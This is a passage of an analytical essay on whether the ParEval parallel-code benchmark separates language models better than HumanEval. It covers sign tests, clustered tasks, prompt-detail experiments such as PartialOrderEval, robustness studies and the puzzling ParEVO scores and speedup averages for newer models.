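The published totals aren't enough for a paired test, but they do limit its possible results.

On HumanEval, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 15 more tasks than the 7-billion one and fails 22. The difference would be significant in a sign test unless the smaller model solved at least 19 of those 22. That is very unlikely, because tasks the larger model fails tend to be hard for the smaller one too, so HumanEval almost certainly separates these two models in this experiment.

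On OpenMP, the larger model solves nine more tasks than the smaller one and fails 20. The difference is significant if the smaller model solves no more than four of those 20, which is plausible but far from certain. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing the results by task shrinks the standard error of a gap by a factor of about √2. That would raise the two ratios of gap to standard error from 2.2 and 1.7 to about 3.1 and 2.4, so both benchmarks would separate the models, and HumanEval would still have the higher ratio.

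ParEval could tell these models apart better than HumanEval if their results were much more closely correlated on parallel tasks than on Python ones. Zi and colleagues have put their materials on GitHub and all eight models are open, so another team could rerun the tasks to check this.

### The reversal on serial code

Of ParEval's 60 serial tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 49 (81.7%) and the 14-billion-parameter one solves 48 (80.0%). A one-task difference is too small to show which model is better at serial C++. Even if the larger model's true lead on serial code were nine points, as on HumanEval, a set of 60 tasks would show a tie or a reversal between 4% and 10% of the time, depending on how closely the two models' results are correlated.

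The serial scores are more useful as a baseline for the OpenMP scores. Both versions use the same problems, so the drop in score reflects the added difficulty of parallel programming. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 8 fewer tasks in OpenMP than in serial C++, and the 7-billion one solves 18 fewer. This difference accounts for the larger model's entire lead on OpenMP.

A Python benchmark can't reveal this kind of difference, which would be a good reason to run ParEval even if HumanEval ranked the models well. The evidence for it is still thin. The two drops differ by 16.7 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if all four scores are independent. The scores share 60 problems, so they aren't independent, and a task-by-task analysis might make the result clearer or weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model loses the fewest tasks. The rest lose between 11 and 18, with no obvious relation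 to size.

### Five problems of each type

The calculations so far also assume that ParEval's 60 problems are independent. But a model that is good at one of the five graph problems is likely to be good at the others.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when tasks are related. In one test, sets of 100 mathematics questions drawn from 100 different templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 questions came from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard formula from survey research predicts most of the increase. With m tasks per group and a correlation of ρ between tasks in the same group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

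1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 between questions built from the same template, but typically only 0.034 between SWE-bench tasks from the same software project. ParEval has 60 problems, five of each type. If problems of the same type had a correlation of 0.74, the 60 would be equivalent to about 15 independent problems. At 0.034, they would be equivalent to about 53. The effective number is probably closer to 53, because the problems within a type are different exercises rather than one exercise with new numbers. With 53 independent problems, the OpenMP gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models falls only from 4.3 standard errors to 4.1.

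There may be no penalty. When Qiu held the mix of subjects and difficulty levels constant across samples of MATH-500, the extra noise disappeared. If the aim is to measure skill at only ParEval's 12 problem types, and any new version would have five problems of each, the choice of types adds no chance error. The penalty applies if the 12 types are meant to represent parallel programming in general.

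*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that the usual 95% confidence intervals contain the true score only 92.5% of the time in simulated tests of 100 questions. A borderline result on only 60 tasks, such as the gap of 2.0 standard errors between the two larger Llama models on serial code, is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

### One run, one harness

Zi and colleagues had each model write one program per task, always choosing the most probable next token. This doesn't necessarily make a score less noisy. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what a piece of code does, Wang found that lowering the temperature mostly replaces noise from the model's answers with noise from the choice of tasks, leaving the total about the same.

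Choosing the most probable token can also change the score itself. In another version of Miller's true-or-false example, the model's chance of being right ranges from one-third to 1 across questions, and always giving the likelier answer raises its average score from 67% to 75%. The effect may differ between models, so some gaps might change if each model made 20 varied attempts.

The choice of test harness affects scores more. The developers' own HumanEval scores are higher than those Zi and colleagues measured, and the gap varies a lot between models. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives 70.7%, 84.1%, 88.4% and 89.6% for the four Qwen models, from smallest to largest. Zi and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter model 11 points lower, but the 14-billion one only 3 points lower. Meta's figures, on Hugging Face's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page, are 72.6% for the 8-billion-parameter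 Llama and 88.4% for the 70-billion one, 10 and 14 points above Zi and colleagues' scores.

One possible cause is the instruction Zi and colleagues added to each HumanEval prompt, which told the model to return only the function body. A model that tends to write out the whole function might lose marks even if its code is good. Differences in how the harnesses extract the code could have the same effect.

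The choice of harness barely changes the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models on HumanEval, which is 4.4 standard errors in Alibaba's figures instead of 4.5. It matters much more for the two larger models, which are only 1.2 points, or two tasks, apart in Alibaba's figures. That is about a third of a standard error, so HumanEval's ability to tell this pair apart depends on one particular test setup.

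### Models near the ceiling

A defender of ParEval can reply that this experiment tests the wrong models. Researchers want harder suites for models near HumanEval's ceiling, and even the best model here fails 22 HumanEval tasks.

Alibaba's HumanEval scores for the two larger Qwen models are both near 90%, too close to distinguish the models, but their OpenMP scores differ by 15 points. The two sets of scores come from different harnesses, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the reply's prediction.

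For stronger models, the comparison shifts in ParEval's favour. Two models that score 95% and 97% on HumanEval are only 0.9 standard errors apart in an unpaired comparison. If they scored around 70% on 60 OpenMP tasks, it would take a gap of about 16 points to separate them, or 9 points with 200 such tasks. A model can lead one that scores 95% on HumanEval by at most 5 points. A harder suite leaves room for a 9-point gap, but the models would have to differ that much on parallel code.

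## What happens when the prompt says more or less

A model may fail a ParEval task because it can't write the parallel code, or only because the prompt doesn't describe the task fully enough. To find out which, Zi and colleagues gave their eight models the same tasks with different amounts of detail in the prompt. The results are their main evidence that ParEval separates models better than HumanEval does.

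### From a bare signature to a solution in words

Each HumanEval or ParEval prompt has a preamble with any imports and helper functions, a description of the task, and the function's signature, which is its first line. Zi and colleagues' method, PartialOrderEval, changes only the description. It produces 41 prompts for every problem in five steps:

1. The team deletes the description. The preamble and signature that remain are the minimal prompt.
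2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, receives the reference solution and describes it step by step as a hint for how to write the function. This description is the maximal prompt. The team made sure that it never contained the complete solution as code.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the largest Qwen model in the experiment, attempts the tasks with the maximal prompts. Where its pass@1 fell below 0.8, the team edited the prompt by hand or generated a new one. Six serial and 19 OpenMP prompts needed this.
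4. Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, condenses each maximal prompt into seven summaries of 10 to 200 words.
5. Deletions produce another 32 prompts. Half of these keep 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the paragraphs, chosen at random. The other half lose a continuous block of 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the sentences. There are four versions at each level.

A partial order is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a 100-word summary is more detailed than a 50-word one, but two prompts that are each missing a different paragraph can't be ranked by detail.

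One ParEval task is to compute an inverse Fourier transform, which rebuilds a signal from its frequencies. The original prompt contains a request for the inverse transform of a list, one worked example with eight numbers, and a note that a function called `fft` already computes the forward transform. The ten-word summary is "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." The maximal prompt breaks the same method into four steps: flipping the sign of each number's imaginary part (conjugation), applying `fft`, flipping the signs again, and dividing everything by the length of the list. It also includes the reason for each step and a warning against integer division, which would cut off the decimals.

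The summaries describe a way to get the result that the original prompt asks for, and even the ten-word summary, which is shorter than the original, includes the trick that makes the task easy. The original prompts therefore don't fit naturally on the scale from minimal to maximal, and a model that does better with a summary may have benefited from being given the method rather than from a clearer statement of the task. In the published version of their paper, Zi and colleagues conclude that length alone doesn't reliably predict performance.

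### How the scores rise

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B:

| Prompt | HumanEval (%) | ParEval OpenMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0 | 48.3 |
| Original prompt | 86.6 | 66.7 |
| 200-word summary | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Maximal prompt | 86.0 | 96.7 |

On HumanEval, the model scores 79.9% with 50-word summaries and 86.0% with 100-word ones, which matches its score with the maximal prompt. Its OpenMP score rises more slowly, and with 200-word summaries it is still 17 points below the score with the maximal prompt. Its score on serial ParEval tasks also rises gradually, from 86.7% at 75 words to 90.0% at 150 and 98.3% with the maximal prompt.

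With the longest prompts, the HumanEval score drops from 92.1% to 86.0%, a difference of ten tasks. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may be redundant or overwhelming. The drop may also be chance, since it is 1.8 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. In a sign test, which pairs the results by task, it would be significant only if no more than five tasks changed from failing to passing.

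The model solves nearly half of the OpenMP tasks without any description, probably because many ParEval functions are named after textbook computations, such as `prefixSum`, so the signature reveals the task. The original description adds 18 points to the signature-only score on OpenMP and 59 points on HumanEval.

### Is ParEval more sensitive to detail?

Zi and colleagues base their case for ParEval on three claims: models need more prompt detail to reach their best scores on it, they gain more from that detail, and the gap between large and small models is wider.

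Whether added prompt detail helps models more on ParEval or HumanEval depends on the starting prompt. From the minimal to the maximal prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gains 58 points on HumanEval and 48 on ParEval's OpenMP tasks. From the original to the maximal prompt, it gains 30 points on OpenMP and loses 0.6 on HumanEval.

The 30-point gain comes partly from how the team built the prompts. The team replaced GPT-4.1's first drafts of the prompts for 19 of the 60 OpenMP tasks. If Qwen2.5-Coder-14B would have failed all 19 with those drafts, it would have scored at most 41 of 60 (68.3%), only one task better than with the original prompts. On the serial tasks, the same assumption gives at most 90%, compared with 80% for the original prompts and 98.3% after the edits. Zi and colleagues report no such repairs for HumanEval, where the model still fails 23 tasks with the maximal prompt.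 Repairing those prompts might have raised the model's final HumanEval score.

The high final scores are good evidence that the model can write correct OpenMP code for nearly all of these problems once it has a suitable description of a solution. Many of its failures on the original prompts must then come from not finding a method or not knowing exactly what the task required, rather than from an inability to write OpenMP. But the final scores don't show how much a typical detailed prompt would help, because the team kept revising the prompts until this model passed.

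Slower convergence may reflect the length of the solution as much as its difficulty. A HumanEval solution is usually a few lines long, so a 100-word summary can cover nearly all of it. A parallel program with several stages takes more words to describe, so a model may need a longer prompt.

### Does the gap between models widen?

The gap between large and small models bears most directly on how well a benchmark tells models apart. With 80% of the paragraphs kept, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model leads the 1.5-billion one by 16.0 points on HumanEval, 29.6 on serial ParEval and 33.8 on OpenMP. The next table compares these gaps with those for the original prompts. The figures in brackets are the gaps divided by their unpaired standard errors, calculated as if each model had made one attempt per task.

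| Benchmark | Gap with original prompts | Gap with 80% of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20.7 (4.5) | 16.0 (3.1) |
| ParEval serial | 28.3 (3.4) | 29.6 (4.2) |
| ParEval OpenMP | 36.7 (4.3) | 33.8 (4.0) |

With the altered prompts, both parts of ParEval separate these two models better than HumanEval does, even after allowing for noise. (The true ratios in the last column are probably somewhat higher, because each score averages four versions of every prompt.) This is the experiment's best evidence for Zi and colleagues' conclusion. But ParEval does better mainly because HumanEval got worse at separating the models. The added detail barely widened the gap between them on the serial tasks and narrowed it slightly on OpenMP. HumanEval with its original prompts still has the highest ratio in the table.

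The team tuned 25 of the 120 ParEval prompts until the 14-billion-parameter model could use them, but did nothing similar for the smaller model. That probably favours the larger one. The sampled paragraphs can also end up out of order. In the inverse Fourier example, the version with 80% of the paragraphs starts with the third step, and the heading about scaling the output sits above the instructions for the first conjugation. The gaps may therefore partly reflect how well each model copes with scrambled instructions. Scrambling could also explain why the larger model scores only 74.7% on HumanEval with these prompts, 12 points below its score with the originals.

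With the most detailed ("maximal") prompts, ParEval is no longer useful for comparing strong models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fails only one serial task and two OpenMP tasks, so even a perfect model could beat it on at most two tasks in either set, far too few for a statistically significant difference.

A benchmark that is sensitive to prompt detail does not necessarily separate models well. If extra detail adds 30 points to both models' scores, the gap between them stays the same. Detail helps to tell two models apart only if one benefits more than the other, and testing for that takes a lot of data. With scores around 60% on 60 tasks, the gap would have to change by about 25 points between two levels of detail for the change to be significant, if all four scores were independent. Pairing by task would lower this figure, but Zi and colleagues do not report such a test.

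### Which details help?

To find out what the longer prompts added, Zi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to list the kinds of information a prompt can contain. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then labelled every summary and maximal prompt. Nearly all the prompts, even the short ones, stated the task's goal. As the prompts got longer, many more of them described the inputs, the outputs, the function's core behaviour, unusual cases such as an empty list, and the steps of an implementation. Mentions of a general algorithm or a data structure increased less.

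The paper's abstract calls input and output specifications, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns "the key drivers" of the improvement. The experiment can't establish this, because longer summaries contain more of everything. Perhaps the implementation steps produced nearly all of the improvement and the input specifications none. Finding out would require adding or removing one kind of detail at a time, which the team leaves to future work.

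### Removing one requirement

Other researchers have removed individual details, though not from ParEval. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to make the task descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Pass@1 fell by 20 to 40 points. In one example, the task was to compute the volume of a triangular prism. Without the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that expected the area of the base as an input, which did not solve the original task. Larger models were less affected than smaller ones but still lost points.

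Some of this loss is weak evidence about the models' ability, because a model can only guess when a description leaves out something that the tests require. A good programmer would ask, but a benchmark of this kind doesn't allow questions. The models were also poor at recognising unclear descriptions. Their judgements scored between −0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, a study from some of the same researchers, compared HumanEval with the harder LiveCodeBench. They tested ten models on three kinds of altered prompts. In one HumanEval task, for example, the model must insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. One version drops that requirement and asks only for the number to go into the list, another uses vaguer words and renames the function,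 and a third adds typos and formatting errors. The average changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The harder benchmark was less sensitive, which Akli and colleagues attribute to the structure of the prompts. HumanEval usually gives each detail once, whereas a LiveCodeBench problem has a long description, constraints, several worked examples and a specification of the input format, and these overlap. If one of them loses a detail, the model can often recover it from another.

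But overall LiveCodeBench scores changed less than the results on individual problems. Vaguer wording made the models fail about 17% of the LiveCodeBench problems they had previously solved, almost the same share as on HumanEval (16%). Across the ten models, however, 411 LiveCodeBench failures became passes, nearly offsetting the 430 passes that became failures. That is roughly what one would expect if the new wording did no harm on average but made each model write a different program, which sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. On HumanEval, only 79 failures became passes while 195 passes became failures, so the vaguer prompts did hurt performance there.

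Akli and colleagues go further and argue that less detail can improve code. In one problem, deleting the upper limit on road lengths led a model to replace a wrong formula with the right one. They suggest that certain words and constraints trigger memorised solutions that don't fit. Their evidence is that at least two models improved on each of 69 LiveCodeBench problems when the wording was vaguer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 58 problems would have met that standard by chance if each model's improvements had fallen on random problems. When requirements were removed, 27 problems met it, compared with about 31 expected by chance. With vaguer wording, 15 problems improved in three or more models, compared with about six expected by chance, so there may be a real effect on a few problems. Chance could explain more of these improvements than this calculation suggests,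 though, because results on problems of middling difficulty are more likely to change in any model.

Changing the prompts can also lower scores without separating the models. In the same study, GPT-5-mini scores 96.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.7% on the original HumanEval prompts. With one requirement removed, they score 86.6% and 86.0%. Both models lose 9.7 points, so the gap between them is still one task, even though both scores are now well below the ceiling.

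Models sometimes respond differently to vaguer wording, which lowers Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score by only 1.3 points but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's by 12.2. This widens the gap between them from 2.9 standard errors to 5.0. Most of DeepSeek's loss came from renaming functions and parameters rather than from rewording the description. Akli and colleagues think this suggests that smaller models use function names to retrieve memorised code. If so, the wider gap reflects a real difference in how the models work. But this pair is among the most extreme of the 45 possible pairs, so it probably overstates the usual effect.

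### Plain language, sequential code or pseudo-code

The most direct test of prompt form for parallel code is *From Prompts to Performance*, from the University of Stuttgart. Bantel, Strack and colleagues (2026) asked models to write task-based parallel programs, which divide the work into many small tasks that run on whichever threads are free. The four problems were estimating π with random numbers, merge sort, matrix multiplication and the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve systems of linear equations. Each prompt gave either a plain-language description, a complete sequential program to parallelise, or a description with a pseudo-code outline of a parallel algorithm.

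The form of the prompt had no statistically significant effect on correctness, and pseudo-code was only marginally better than the other two forms. The models differed a lot, with ChatGPT-5 writing correct programs most often, Gemini-3 second, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B far behind. All three did well when the system for running the tasks was OpenMP but poorly when it was HPX, a less common C++ library.

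The errors suggest why this result differs from the large gains that Zi and colleagues found. Many of the programs failed because of missing headers, outdated names or mistakes in how a library passes data between tasks. A frequent HPX error was writing `hpx::parallel::for_loop` where the current name is `hpx::experimental::for_loop`. An outline of the algorithm doesn't help with such mistakes, and the algorithms were familiar enough that a strong model probably knows them already. When the researchers allowed minor and moderate corrections, every model reached 100% on several problems. Extra detail helps when it supplies what the model lacks. The older and mostly smaller models in Zi and colleagues' experiment may have lacked a method, while these models more often lacked correct details of the library.

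The 2024 ParEval translation experiments fit this account. Including a correct serial program in the prompt helped CodeLlama-7B a great deal with OpenMP but did not help GPT-3.5.

Four problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect of prompt form or to rank the models with much confidence. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that a set of parallel-programming tasks must be sensitive to prompt detail to show large differences between models.

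### Do better models care less about wording?

The Stuttgart result may also reflect a more general pattern, in which models that are good at a task do it well however they are asked. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from classifying film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the phrasing, number of examples, random added characters and temperature, but not the meaning. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

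Robustness rose with accuracy, which accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness across the pairs of models and datasets. On the film reviews, where all the models scored 95 to 97%, they answered 81 to 94% of the questions consistently. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mostly from mastering a particular task rather than from a general trait of the model, and that researchers could reasonably study it less.

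This relationship is partly arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right can't change its answers often. The researchers therefore compare their results with a random baseline. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each version of every question would get all 24 versions of a question right only 48% of the time, and the models did far better than that. But the baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard. A model that always solved the same 97 of 100 questions and always failed the other three would have the same accuracy and be perfectly consistent. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that some questions are harder than others, which was already clear. The two easiest datasets also have only two possible answers per question, which makes it easier to repeat an answer by chance.

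Even in this study, accuracy doesn't fully explain consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model is consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

The evidence from code is less favourable. Akli and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, which scored 96.3% on HumanEval, lost 7.3 points when the wording became vaguer. Thirteen tasks went from pass to fail and only one went the other way, which is very unlikely to be chance. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 code models HumanEval tasks in up to 90 rewordings each, such as versions written as if by a frustrated, excited or tired programmer. They found no significant correlation between a model's pass@1 and its stability. The estimate was −0.43, so the better models were, if anything,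 less stable.

Ma and colleagues describe performance and stability as largely separate, but 14 models are too few to establish that. The 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.25, which includes a strong negative relationship. Their stability measure also favours weak models. It tracks how much the score on a task changes with the wording, so a model that fails every version of a task counts as perfectly stable on it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analyses 132,000 prompt variations, finds that prompts with better average results also give more stable ones. This is closer to the link Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, but it holds across prompts rather than models.

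The answer for rewordings, whatever it is, doesn't carry over to PartialOrderEval. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only changes that preserve a question's meaning, and they say their conclusions may not extend further. Adding the steps of a solution changes the task itself. A strong model may be unaffected by typos but still depend on a description of what to compute.

### Does rewording change the ranking?

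For someone comparing models, a change in the models' ranking matters more than a drop in every score. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typos, extra characters, added context and paraphrases to eight benchmarks, including HumanEval. A single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), by contrast, finds that paraphrasing lowers scores but leaves rankings largely intact. Both findings can be true, because nearly tied models can swap places without changing the overall order much. The 63% figure doesn't show how many of the swaps involved models that the original benchmark could reliably separate.

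Romanou and colleagues also offer a useful way to describe the problem. They divide the variance in a model's results into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

The first part of the variance comes from differences between tasks, and the second from differences between versions of the same task. Suppose a model passes half of its attempts. All the variance is in the first part if the model passes every version of half the tasks and no version of the others, and all of it is in the second if the model passes half the versions of every task. Pass@1 is 50% either way, but in the second case the result on any single task depends entirely on the wording. For some models, the second part made up as much as half of the total variance. That share is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the team ran each prompt only once and so couldn't separate that effect from ordinary randomness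 in the answers.

### Choosing a level of detail

A model's score on a code benchmark depends on how much detail the prompt gives. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B can score 48%, 67% or 97% on the same 60 OpenMP problems, depending on the description. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore include the exact prompts and use the same ones for every model in a comparison. They should especially disclose whether a prompt describes only the desired result or also a method. If it gives a method, the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can turn instructions into code; otherwise, it also tests whether the model can find a solution.

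Before deciding how detailed a prompt should be, the benchmark's makers should check that it states everything the tests require. Missing requirements are common even in carefully written benchmarks. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks for AI agents, looked for requirements that are missing from the prompt and that most models with passing solutions ignore. It found some in every benchmark on which it ran the quick version of this check. Adding the missing requirements to the prompt makes a benchmark fairer, but adding the steps of a solution changes what it tests.

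Reporting scores at several levels of prompt detail is more informative, and three may be enough: the signature alone, a complete statement of the task, and a description of a solution. A model that fails the second but passes the third probably lacks a method. One that fails all three may lack sufficient knowledge of the programming system. Benchmark designers should choose the levels before seeing any results and should not tune the prompts on a model being compared, because the prompts may then suit that model better than the others.

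More prompts don't make up for a shortage of problems, just as repeated attempts don't. PartialOrderEval has 41 prompts for each OpenMP problem, but only 60 such problems. Showing that two models respond differently to detail requires reporting how much the gap between them changes, along with the standard error of that change.

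## ParEval scores of newer models and how the test setup changes them

All the ParEval scores cited so far are for models from 2024 or earlier. In *ParEVO*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These models' scores differ by up to 66 points, but the largest gaps are hard to believe.

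### One benchmark, three ways to write parallel code

The ParEVO team, from Yale University and Google DeepMind, mainly wanted to improve models. It fine-tuned several to use ParlayLib, a C++ library of parallel operations such as sorting, filtering and prefix sums. ParEval doesn't cover ParlayLib, so the team adapted the prompts by hand to ask for it. It did the same for Rust with its parallel library, Rayon. For comparison, it also ran many of the models on ParEval's OpenMP tasks.

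Two of the authors work for Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models in the comparison, and a Google research award helped fund the work. The paper discloses this and describes the two authors' role as advisory.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of programs that compiled, then the pass@1 percentage. Gemini-2.5-Parlay is the team's fine-tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | ParlayLib | OpenMP | Rust |
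|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25 / 23 | 78 / 72 | 97 / 82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Parlay | 81 / 58 | 94 / 71 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 61 / 41 | 91 / 65 | 63 / 49 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-Instruct | 51 / 28 | 86 / 55 | 61 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 93 / 11 | 98 / 35 | 82 / 45 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 80 / 27 | 97 / 26 | 77 / 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 / 5 | 97 / 7 | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 93 / 5 | 95 / 6 | – |

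The results cover 59 problems. Gemini 3 Pro leads Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct by seven points on OpenMP, which is only 0.8 standard errors by the one-attempt formula without pairing. Its lead over GPT-5 Thinking is about 10 standard errors.

### Code that compiles and then fails

In the OpenMP column, GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 have two of the highest compilation rates but the two lowest pass rates. Of the programs that compile, 92% of Gemini 3 Pro's pass, compared with 6% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

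These scores look even stranger beside older results. GPT-4 solved 60% of ParEval's OpenMP tasks in 2024, and the smallest Llama model in Zi and colleagues' experiment, which has one billion parameters, solved 10%. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that GPT-5 Thinking is worse at OpenMP than both models.

Neither the paper nor its appendices explain the low scores, and the ParEVO team's conference slides repeat GPT-5 Thinking's ParlayLib results without comment. The paper argues that language models tend to write race conditions. That would fit the pattern, since a program with a race compiles normally and then gives wrong answers. But some ParEval problems offer little opportunity for races. In the five transform problems, each element can be processed independently, and a model that solved only those would score about 8%.

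Results from other tests also suggest that the models don't simply lack ability. In the Stuttgart study of task-based programs, ChatGPT-5 wrote correct code more often than Gemini-3. On ComputeEval, a set of 232 CUDA problems, Nvidia measured a pass@1 of 58% for GPT-5 and 52% for Claude Opus 4.0, an earlier model than the one in ParEVO.

Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, come closest to repeating the test. They had GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, write several OpenMP solutions to each of 54 ParEval problems, then compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. They don't report a pass rate, but a model that passed 6% of the time would rarely produce the two correct solutions needed for a pair.

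A fault in the test setup could also produce programs that compile but fail. ParEVO's prompt asks for only the body of the function, in a marked code block. If the harness failed to find the code and inserted an empty body, the program would usually still compile, but it would compute nothing. A limit on output length could have the same effect if the model used it up on reasoning, as probably happened to GPT-5 in the quantum-code audit. The harness may also have rejected working programs because its text search didn't find the OpenMP instructions it expected.

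The high compilation rates make some other explanations less likely. An answer that stopped partway through the code would usually leave a bracket open and fail to compile. An answer that repeated the whole function inside its own body would also fail to compile, because C++ doesn't allow one function to be defined inside another.

Two patterns in the results favour a technical cause. First, GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same results in every column, although they come from different companies. With ParlayLib, both pass 5% of the time, and their average speedups are 0.43 and 0.42. Second, code from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B compiles more often than code from the instruct version but passes less often. Base models are worse at following formatting instructions, so this could happen if the harness counted answers without usable code as successful builds, but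 it could also happen if base models wrote worse programs.

A fault in the setup is therefore more likely than an inability to write OpenMP code, but the published results don't identify one. Because the scores are above zero, any such fault must have affected only some attempts or some problems. Until someone examines the failed programs, the scores are not good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is better at parallel programming than GPT-5 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.5.

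### The library changes the ranking

Gemini 3 Pro passes 23% of the time with ParlayLib, 72% with OpenMP and 82% with Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct passes 41%, 65% and 49% of the time, so it leads by 18 points with ParlayLib but trails by 7 with OpenMP and 33 with Rust.

The swap in rank between ParlayLib and OpenMP is only moderately strong evidence, because Gemini 3 Pro's lead on OpenMP is small enough to be chance. The gap between the models shifts by 25 points, or about 2.1 standard errors if all four scores are independent. Between ParlayLib and Rust, the gap shifts by 51 points, or 4.3 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

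The choice of library mostly affects whether the code compiles. Of Gemini 3 Pro's programs that compile, 92% pass with either ParlayLib or OpenMP. The Qwen model's pass rates are also close, at 67% and 71%. Gemini 3 Pro's low ParlayLib score therefore comes mainly from difficulty using an uncommon library's functions correctly, rather than from poor parallel reasoning.

Small mistakes can stop a program from compiling. On a problem that involves sorting complex numbers by magnitude, Gemini 2.5 Pro called `parlay::sort` and its code never compiled. The fine-tuned version called `parlay::sort_inplace`, which worked. Fine-tuning can also cause such errors. On a geometry problem, the team's fine-tuned DeepSeek model repeatedly called `parlay::convex_hull`, a function that doesn't exist, and never passed.

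Gemini 3 Pro's score is puzzling even as a measure of familiarity with ParlayLib, because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's code compiles 84% of the time with the library and passes 54% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also generated most of ParEVO's training examples by varying ones that the team had written, and 13,820 of its 29,700 attempts (47%) compiled and passed their tests. Those tasks were different and came with an example to follow, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the model can use ParlayLib much more successfully when the prompt contains some ParlayLib code.

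ParEVO's abstract reports that the system outperforms Gemini 3 Pro on ParEval, but this result also depends on the library. With ParlayLib, Gemini-2.5-Parlay passes 58% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 23%, while with OpenMP they pass 71% and 72% of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that ParlayLib suits language models better than OpenMP because its functions hide the details of threads and synchronisation. In their own results, however, eight of the nine models tested with both libraries pass more often with OpenMP, including the one trained for ParlayLib. The exception, StarCoder2-15B, passes 27% of the time with ParlayLib and 26% with OpenMP.

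This makes "parallel programming ability" too broad a name for what one column measures. The ParlayLib scores matter to people who work with that library, but a user who only wants a correct parallel program could let the model use OpenMP.

### An average speedup of 445, or 6.75

The averaging method changes ParEVO's speed results even more than the library changes its pass rates. On 32 threads, Gemini 3 Pro's OpenMP programs have an arithmetic mean speedup of 445. Their geometric mean speedup, the nth root of the product of n speedups, is 6.75.

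A speedup of 445 on 32 threads can't come from parallelism alone. Yang and colleagues trace the largest speedups to problems such as finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. ParEval's sequential baseline for that problem uses nested loops to try every pair of start and end points, about five billion pairs for a list of 100,000 numbers. A better algorithm passes through the list once, so it can be thousands of times faster even on a single thread.

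The geometric mean is much less sensitive to such outliers. A speedup of 26,000 on one of the 59 problems would add about 441 to the arithmetic mean, but it would multiply the geometric mean by only 1.19 (26,000^(1/59)).

The team also calculated geometric means without the programs whose speedup exceeded 32, the number of threads. Here are the three averages for some of the models:

| Model and library | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean without speedups above 32 |
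|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenMP | 445.14 | 6.75 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Parlay, OpenMP | 373.78 | 7.77 | 3.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, OpenMP | 10.47 | 2.77 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek-Parlay, ParlayLib | 126.16 | 3.14 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ParlayLib | 6.88 | 2.75 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Rust | 7.32 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

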